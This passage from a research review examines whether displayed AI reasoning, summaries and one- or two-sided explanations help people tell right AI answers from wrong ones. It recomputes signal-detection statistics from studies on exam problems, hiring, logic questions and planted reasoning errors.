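| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in each group, these results are only suggestive. A difference as large as none versus four salads would arise by chance about one time in eleven. One of the "empty" explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That is a claim, though not a real reason, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. The salad was also not clearly a wrong choice, so the experiment shows trust and compliance, not overreliance.

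In a decomposition, an empty explanation would be a subanswer that restates its question or the final answer, such as "Which composer had the longer life? Schubert, because his lifespan was greater." If such steps raise acceptance, an experiment that compares answers with reasoning only to bare answers can't show whether the reasoning's content made the difference. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend adding a group that sees empty explanations.

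Poor explanations can also make people trust an AI less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. People shown plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI worked were less likely to follow it than people shown no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In both studies, people could form their own view of the song or image. A novice reading about an unfamiliar subject may have no such view to compare with the explanation.

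### Unpacking a possibility

Describing a possibility in more detail can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler explained this effect in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If *s* is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of a hypothesis *H* rather than its alternative *A* is:

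$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

Suppose a car won't start and an AI system blames an electrical fault. A reader assigns a support of 4 to that explanation and 6 to "some other cause", so they judge an electrical fault to be 40% likely. The system then lists three electrical faults: a flat battery, a failed starter motor and a blown fuse. If the reader assigns each a support of 3, the total for an electrical fault rises to 9 and its judged probability to 60%, though nothing about the car has changed. If the system had instead listed other causes and doubled their support to 12, the reader would have judged an electrical fault to be only 25% likely.

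The effect can be large even among professionals. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) gave experienced auditors information about a client and asked how likely various events were. Splitting one hypothesis into four that were together equivalent to it more than doubled its perceived likelihood.

The higher estimate isn't necessarily worse, because the list may remind a reader of a real possibility they had overlooked. The danger is that displayed reasoning usually unpacks only the answer the AI system has chosen. The formula is also only an approximation. It implies that people's probabilities for two opposing hypotheses add up to one, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports experiments in which the sums were sometimes above one and sometimes below it.

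Support theory applies most directly to subanswers that list different ways an answer could be true. For example, the car has an electrical fault if any one of the three parts has failed. A chain of reasoning is different because the argument normally needs every step, so each additional step is another chance to go wrong.

### When likely steps make an unlikely chain

If an argument needs six independent subanswers, and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is:

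$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

Suppose an argument has six steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all six are right is about 53%, so a reader who is 90% sure of the whole argument because every step seems convincing is overconfident by 37 percentage points. Confirming three of the steps raises the chance only to 73%.

People often overestimate how likely several events are to happen together, which can make an argument with many steps seem stronger than it is. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether experience with the individual events would improve these estimates. The estimates followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. Experience with the individual steps of an argument may therefore not be enough to prevent overconfidence in the whole.

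Some people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. In a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 87% of participants who read about a staid man called Bill thought he was more likely to be an accountant who played jazz for a hobby than to play jazz for a hobby. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that the error occurs at rates of 80% or more for some events but is very rare for others. The same error might make a false step seem more likely when it fits the rest of a story well, though these experiments did not involve AI reasoning.

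The 53% figure also depends on how the steps relate to one another. The chance of a sound argument can be quite different with the same six subanswers, each still 90% likely to be right at first:

| Situation | Chance that the argument holds |
|---|---|
| All six must be right, and errors are independent | 53% |
| All six must be right, and errors always occur together | 90% |
| All six must be right, and no two errors ever occur together | 40% |
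| Any four right subanswers are enough, and errors are independent | 98% |
| All six must be right, but the model corrects half of its independent errors before answering | 74% |

Errors may occur together if, for example, all the subanswers come from the same unreliable webpage. But multiplying the probabilities is correct even when the steps depend on one another, if "90% likely" means that each step is 90% likely *given that the earlier steps are right*.

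Extra subanswers strengthen an argument when they provide separate evidence for the same conclusion. For example, if six independent studies each have a 90% chance of being right and the conclusion needs only four of them, the two extra studies make the argument stronger. A reader therefore has to know whether the argument needs every subanswer or only some of them before multiplying their probabilities.

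Finally, an answer can be right even when a step is wrong. If an AI system wrongly says that Mozart died in 1790, it can still correctly conclude that he lived longer than Schubert. So 53% is the chance that all six steps are right, and the chance that the answer is right may be higher.

### Does agreement look like proof?

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether people find an AI system more convincing when its partial assessments agree, even if that agreement is no evidence of accuracy. The 240 participants, who had all bought or evaluated used cars, each judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. Some people in each half also received written explanations.

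The three verdicts came from separate requests to the same model, GPT-5.1. Three car experts decided the right answers. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time both when the partial verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from experience that the accuracy was the same in both cases.

The table combines the groups with and without explanations. The values of d′ and *c* come from the group percentages.

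| Partial verdicts | Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 0.23 | −0.43 |
| Agree | Shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.17 | −0.76 |
| Disagree | Hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| Disagree | Shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 0.42 | −0.30 |

When people could see that the partial verdicts agreed, they followed both right and wrong advice more often. Their accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 percentage points, but only because right advice was much more common than wrong advice, as with the invented display A. They didn't get better at telling right advice from wrong, and the small fall in d′ is not reliable evidence that they got worse.

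Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference to people's decisions, although the researchers had predicted that the partial verdicts would help most in these cases. Perhaps people didn't know whether the disagreement was a warning sign, since the display didn't tell them. The study didn't record whether they looked at the partial verdicts, so they may also have missed the disagreement.

Across all the cars, showing the partial verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3.7 points or more. The analysis of right and wrong advice was exploratory, and there were only eight cars with wrong advice where the partial verdicts agreed and eight where they disagreed. Still, the increase in following advice was much clearer when the partial verdicts agreed than when they disagreed (p < 0.001).

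Two independent appraisers who reach the same verdict are more likely to be right than either one alone, so it is generally reasonable to treat agreement as a good sign. But here the same model made both assessments and could have made the same mistake twice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier evidence that people treat matching sources as separate confirmations even when the sources rely on each other, and that instructions to disregard such overlap don't stop them.

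The result applies best to decompositions in which each subanswer is a separate consideration about the same conclusion. For example, an AI system might break down the question of whether a car is overpriced into whether its mileage is high, whether its bodywork is worn and whether similar cars cost less. If all three subanswers are yes, a reader could easily take them as independent confirmations, even though they all come from the same model. Having more than two subanswers might strengthen the impression of consensus, but this experiment didn't test that.

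It applies less well to a chain such as the Mozart example. Mozart's date of birth and Schubert's date of death answer different questions, so neither confirms the other, unlike the two partial verdicts on a car, which answer the same question and can agree or disagree. A reader may still be reassured that the steps fit together and lead to the answer, even though a wrong date can fit just as well as the right one.

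## Do people judge AI answers better when they see the reasoning?

Seeing an AI system's reasoning usually makes people more willing to accept its answers. The evidence that it also helps them tell right answers from wrong ones is weaker, and the experimental results are mixed.

### What did earlier experiments find?

Many early experiments reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. With a gap that large, people could have become more accurate just by agreeing with the AI more often.

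Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the LSAT questions. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

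Language models write more fluent explanations than earlier systems did, but studies of them have found a similar result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims and relied too heavily on a model's explanation when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

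Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. The researchers suggested that the field put less effort into studying explanations.

The same team has since reached a different result for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies. They included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found that people gained more from working with an AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

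This gain doesn't show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. It is measured by comparing people who had an AI with people who had none, so the experiments may not have included a group that saw only the AI's answers. It also doesn't separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. People gained more when the AI was better than they were, which is when agreeing with it more often would help. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants.

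### Exam problems that people couldn't solve

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an argument about physics but probably couldn't find the answer themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. The participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers, four to problems that everyone saw and four to problems drawn at random from a larger set. They received $3 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgment.

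The experiment had five groups of 25 people:

- One group saw only the problem and R1's answer.
- One group also saw R1's raw reasoning trace.
- One group saw a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini in under 250 words.
- One group saw a one-sided explanation. DeepSeek V3 wrote it after receiving the answer and an instruction to explain why it was correct, even if it was wrong.
- One group saw a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

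The values of d′ and *c* below are arithmetic on the paper's percentages and do not appear in the paper.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
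| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's own figures for the trace don't fit this description. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so d′ rose from 0.16 to 0.57, about the same as with the two-sided explanation. Slightly different numbers in another table imply that acceptance rose from 60.9% to 76.0% for right answers and from about 53% to 55% for wrong ones, which also puts d′ at about 0.2 without the trace and 0.6 with it.

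The description fits the one-sided explanation a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four points. But acceptance of right answers rose by nearly 14 points, so d′ still increased.

The paper's figures for false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also conflict with its summary. According to the introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer. In the results, false trust was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace and 43.9% for the one-sided explanation.

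### Is the improvement real?

These results don't establish that traces help either, because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 6 percentage points without the trace and by 21 points with it. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 15-point improvement is about −4 to 34 points. Half of the judgments also concern the same four problems, so a different four might have given a different result.

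The paper's main tests compare each display with the two-sided explanation, and none compares the trace with the bare answer. People judged answers almost as accurately with the trace as with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.933). They were more accurate with the two-sided explanation than with the bare answer in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems (p = 0.032). But the simple difference was 7.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so even this improvement is uncertain.

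There is somewhat better evidence that a two-sided explanation is safer than a one-sided one. People accepted 46.9% of wrong answers with the two-sided explanation and 58.0% with the one-sided one (p = 0.017 in the same kind of statistical model).

People who saw the trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw the two-sided explanation. But d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same for both displays. The displays may therefore differ mainly in how readily people accept an answer. If so, the two-sided explanation would suit a task where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

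### Convincing and unconvincing traces

The strongest sign of persuasion is in how people responded to traces they found helpful. After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it. The paper reports percentages for these two groups of judgments, from which we can work out the underlying counts:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
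|---|---|---|
| Trace rated helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and barely distinguished right ones from wrong ones. They told the two apart mostly when they found the trace unhelpful. So a trace that makes sense to a novice may persuade them whether or not the answer is right, while one that seems confused may be a useful warning. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong may have called its reasoning unhelpful for that reason.

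People rated the raw trace helpful 56.5% of the time, less often than any other display. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time, even though DeepSeek V3 wrote it without seeing R1's reasoning. So when people feel they understand how an AI reached its answer, that doesn't reliably mean they have seen its reasoning.

The results also varied with how well people thought they knew the problem. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said how well they knew the problem, and anyone who claimed to know the solution had to give it. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

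| | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who already had an answer could compare it with the AI's, and they did best when they saw no reasoning. People without an answer did no better than guessing when they saw only the AI's answer, but every display of reasoning raised their accuracy above 50%. The top row is the least reliable because few people claimed to know the answer. The 61.5% for the two-sided explanation fits 8 correct judgments out of 13. Participants also chose their own categories, so the people in a row may differ between displays.

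### When people know something the AI doesn't

People judging an AI's answer may know things the AI doesn't, such as what a job candidate was like in person. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge.

Their 752 participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 invented candidates, with ten past decisions to learn from. For the first 20, they saw the same information as the AI, ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the last 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. For every candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but never found out which decisions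 were correct.

The correct decisions came from a formula that gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. Suppose one candidate scores 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for personality fit, while another scores 3 for all three. The first candidate looks better to the AI, which doesn't have the personality fit ratings. But the first candidate's weighted total is 10.3 and the second's is 11.1, so the second is more likely to be a correct hire. The AI could reason perfectly about education and experience and still recommend the wrong person. Checking its steps one by one would not reveal the problem, just as it would not reveal the missing birth dates in the Mozart example.

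One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. The other two saw an edited version of the reasoning by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The brief version contained one line of argument for the recommendation, and the extensive version contained three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
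| Final decision agreed with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from the first 20 to the last 20 | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone correctly agreed with the AI less often once they had the extra rating, but people who saw reasoning adjusted less. They agreed with the AI about four points more often than people who saw none (p < 0.001), and their accuracy rose by less (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and p = 0.002 for extensive reasoning).

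A hiring decision has only two possible answers, so whenever a person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Deferring to the AI therefore raises accuracy only if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people for the first 20 candidates and less accurate for the last 20. If people are right in 70% of disagreements, then every 100 times they defer, they lose 70 correct decisions and gain 30. A 4.4-point rise in agreement, as with the extensive version, would then lower their accuracy by about 1.8 points.

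The claim that reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge overstates the result. Even with the extensive version, people kept more than four fifths of the improvement that the extra rating brought. A smaller improvement also doesn't necessarily mean a worse final score. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning made people modestly more accurate when they had the same information as the AI, so part of the extensive version's 3.2-point shortfall in improvement may reflect higher starting accuracy rather than lower final accuracy.

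Three lines of argument had about the same effect as one, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident. But Chen and colleagues measured decisions, which people may change less readily than a confidence rating. The agreement rates combine right and wrong recommendations, so we can't use them to work out how d′ changed.

### More trust without better answers

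Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logic questions, selected so that an AI chatbot was right on exactly five. Participants had to consult the chatbot at least once about each question, then chose their own answer. The experiment therefore measured how well people answered with the AI's help, which depends on their own reasoning as well as on how they judged the AI's answers.

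The answer-only and summary groups used GPT-5. Its raw reasoning isn't available, so the full-trace group used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. This group read the trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Average score people thought they had | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
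| How interesting and exciting the AI was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Average length of session | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

Summaries raised trust but did not improve scores. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to +0.2 questions out of ten for the difference in scores, so any benefit was small. The summary group's sessions also took 16 minutes longer than the answer-only group's, partly because they included extra questions about the reasoning.

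The full-trace group scored significantly lower than the answer-only group (p < 0.001). Copying every AI answer would have earned a score of 5, and this group's score was the closest to that. When participants described how they had used the chatbot, 35% of the full-trace group said they mostly took its answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Only about a fifth of the full-trace group said they had formed their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. Some found the traces too long and asked the chatbot to shorten them.

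We can't be sure that reading the trace caused the lower scores, because this group also used a different model. Both models got five questions right, but one may have written more persuasively than the other. The button is another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have encouraged people to think for themselves. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5.

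Participants in every group greatly overestimated their scores, and the full-trace group did so the most, by 2.44 questions. Neither summaries nor full traces helped people tell which of their own answers were right. The AUC, which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.59 with bare answers, 0.59 with summaries and 0.56 with full traces, where 0.5 is chance.

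Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who rated the AI as more interesting and exciting to use overestimated their own scores more, even when the analysis accounted for differences in trust. This might mean that people mistake a pleasant interaction for a successful one. But participants rated the AI at the end, so those who thought they had done well may have rated it more highly as a result.

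### Why do the results differ?

The two experiments with raw traces had opposite results. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the share of answers people judged correctly was about 7 points higher with the trace, while in the one by Fernandes and colleagues, people scored about 7 points lower with it. The second result is much more certain statistically, but the first experiment made a fairer comparison because every group saw answers from the same model.

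One likely reason for the difference is that people were better able to work out the logic questions for themselves. On the exam problems, people who saw only the AI's answer were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, so almost any information might have helped. On the logic questions, people who saw only the answer scored higher than the AI, so they were already correcting some of its mistakes. Reading a long argument may have led them to stop doing so.

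This can't be the whole explanation, because people also answered LSAT questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and explanations greatly improved their accuracy. Those explanations may have been easier to check than a summary of a model's reasoning, but no experiment has compared the two on the same questions.

How often the AI is wrong also affects which display looks best. The next table shows what share of judgments would have been correct in the exam experiment if the AI had been right more or less often. The calculation assumes that people would still accept right and wrong answers at the same rates, although they might trust an AI more if they knew it was reliable.

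| AI answers that are right | Answer only | Raw trace | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.7% | 51.8% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| 90% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 66.2% |

People judge answers best with the two-sided explanation when most answers are wrong, and with the trace when most are right. The one-sided explanation is slightly worse than the bare answer when most answers are wrong and almost as good as the trace when most are right, even though people's ability to spot mistakes doesn't change.

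In the hiring task, people could use what they knew about personality fit to recognize a wrong recommendation, but not to find a faulty step, since the reasoning never mentioned personality. On the exam and logic questions, people had the same information as the AI, and a mistake could in principle show up in the reasoning.

Finally, the displays gave readers very different material. In one example from the paper by Palod and colleagues, R1 solved an integral correctly. In the raw trace, R1 checks whether a property it used is always valid, then works through the derivation. The summary replaces the derivation with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations", so a reader couldn't find an error in it. The two-sided explanation lists mistakes somebody could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any that R1 made, so its warnings could apply just as well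 to a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues edited Gemini's reasoning so that every line of argument led to the recommendation. This may have removed the hesitations and dead ends that could alert a reader to a weak answer. The models in all three experiments also date from 2025 or earlier. If newer models make fewer visible mistakes in their reasoning when their answers are wrong, unconvincing reasoning will become a less useful warning.

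Fernandes and colleagues propose an experiment to test one of these explanations. Participants would all do the same kind of task, but for some questions they could check the AI's answer with one click, using a calculator, a search engine or a test of the code. If showing the reasoning improves people's judgment only on those questions, it helps by showing them what to check.

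## Which errors in displayed reasoning do people notice?

Someone who accepts a wrong answer after reading the reasoning may have missed the flaw, or noticed it and accepted the answer anyway. Most of the experiments so far recorded only the final decision, but others asked people whether the reasoning contained an error.

### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one moral scenario each. Each worker saw an image with a short description, an AI system's chain of thought about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and the researchers checked that it was sound before planting errors in some of it. They created omissions by deleting a sentence that mattered to the verdict, contradictions by reversing one sentence's claim so that it conflicted with the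 others, and inventions by adding a plausible detail found in neither the image nor the description.

The workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The d′ values are calculated from the percentages and compare how often workers reported errors in flawed and clean reasoning.

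| Reasoning | Reported an error | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants didn't have to point to the error, so some who said "yes" may not have found the planted one. If 15.5% of people would have reported an error whatever they read, about 28% of those who read reasoning with an omission noticed it, compared with about 60% for each of the other two errors.

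Readers can notice a contradiction by comparing one step with another, and a made-up claim by comparing a step with the source. To notice an omission, they have to compare the steps with their own idea of what the argument needs.

The rate for inventions is probably high because the image was right beside the text. An error is harder to catch when the reader has to look up the fact, such as the date of Mozart's death. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* describes a study of people learning statistics from a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. According to Stevens News, the researchers recruited 177 participants and programmed the errors in advance. Most participants struggled to detect the errors, even though they could use reading materials and the internet.

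### Does agreeing with an answer stop people looking for errors?

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system (r = 0.82). People who reported an error tended to agree less (r = −0.29) and trust less (r = −0.45). People who like a verdict may not look hard at the reasoning, but it's equally possible that noticing an error makes people less likely to agree with the verdict. The question about errors came first, so people who reported one may have wanted their later answers to be consistent with it. Park and colleagues say their findings don't show that agreement reduces attention.

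The evidence about the effect of the verdict is better, because each scenario had one version with a right verdict (one that matched the label in the collection of scenarios) and one with a wrong verdict. The table shows how often people reported an error.

| Reasoning | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |

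People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even in clean reasoning. With a wrong verdict, d′, calculated as before, fell from 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions, from 1.9 to 1.5 for contradictions, and from 1.8 to 1.4 for inventions. So a wrong verdict seems to have made people readier to report an error, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 4% represents only about four people. Some of the 27% may also have been right to report an error, because reasoning that leads to a wrong moral verdict has arguably gone wrong somewhere, even if no single sentence is faulty.

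People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who read reasoning without one (ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while people who reported an error trusted it much less (1.99). Omissions were the error people most often missed while also reporting high agreement or trust. The rate was 27.5% in one of the paper's tables and 35–42% in another, compared with 9–15% for the other two errors.

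Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning sounded hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it sounded confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages seem to include responses to reasoning without errors, although the paper describes them as averages over the three kinds of error, which would give about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, as well as less likely to notice real ones.

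### When the mistake is a missing subquestion

Suppose someone with a suitcase asks an AI system which of two airlines is cheaper, and the system breaks the question into smaller ones: "What is airline A's fare? £60. What is airline B's fare? £75. Which fare is lower? Airline A's. Answer: airline A." Airline A charges £30 for a suitcase and airline B carries it free, so the trip costs £90 with A and £75 with B. The final answer is wrong even though the answers to all three smaller questions are true.

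As with the missing birth dates in the Mozart example, the evaluator would not find the mistake by checking every subanswer. They have to think of the suitcase fee without a prompt from the display.

AI systems that check text have similar trouble noticing missing facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the judge. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50–63%, where 50% is chance. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note.

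Park and colleagues found that the wording of the question also matters. When they asked an AI judge only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79%, and its false alarms stayed at 20%. When they told it to look for missing premises, it caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. A person could likewise write down what an answer needs before reading the AI's subquestions, although neither study tested this with people.

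People don't always find omissions harder to notice than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. This result may differ from Park's because physicians know what a reply to a patient should include, whereas a moral argument has no standard list of contents.

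An omission isn't always clearly an error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention. When six physicians each wrote their own notes for the six cases with omissions, 21 of the 36 notes left out the item the AI had omitted. The invention described procedures that nobody had performed, and five of the six physicians removed it.

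Published mathematics has gaps of this kind too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into a formal language. An AI audit then found that seven papers had left out an assumption that the theorem needed to be true. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, so a specialist would probably supply them without noticing the gap. The same habit would mislead the airline passenger, who might assume without thinking that both fares include a suitcase.

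Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six AI models. They report omissions in 56–68% of the reasoning chains, but also that only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains contained any error. The 56–68% may be a share of the errors rather than of all the chains.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered to the model?

A reader who finds a faulty step may want to know which later steps depended on it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested for this dependence in reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school maths problems. They deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one.

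Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions asking which one of four marked earlier sentences a target sentence depended on. Participants even saw how the rewritten sentence began. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a science or technical background did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. Most people chose the same answer on half of the questions, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

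One question shows why the task was so hard. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model wrote something different in place of the target sentence, beginning "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting the earlier mention of 60 metres made no such difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

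People scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The second score is worse than guessing, perhaps because the logical connections led people to the wrong choice. Someone who chose the sentence that gives the length, for example, would have correctly identified the logical support for the target and still got the question wrong. The low scores therefore show that people can't tell from the text how the model came to write it, but not that they can't follow the argument or find a mistake in it.

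An evaluator who finds a false step can't conclude that the model would have answered differently without it. This fits what Radhakrishnan and colleagues found when they planted mistakes in the reasoning.

### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant errors because they can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many errors there were. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in published papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. This didn't show how many mistakes the checker had missed, so the researchers planted 90 more, and the checker found 60% of those. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares display formats. It also used planted errors, one in each flawed trace, because natural errors are hard to control.

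A planted error may be easier to notice than a real one. When Park and colleagues reversed one sentence, the other sentences still contradicted it. A model that makes its own mistake may carry it through the later steps, so that they all agree. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how a single wrong claim can make a proof unsound with no visible sign of the error, even though the rest of the proof is valid step by step. But real reasoning may also go wrong in several places, which would give readers more chances to notice. No experiment here compares planted and natural errors on the same task, so it is uncertain which kind is easier to notice, and by how much.

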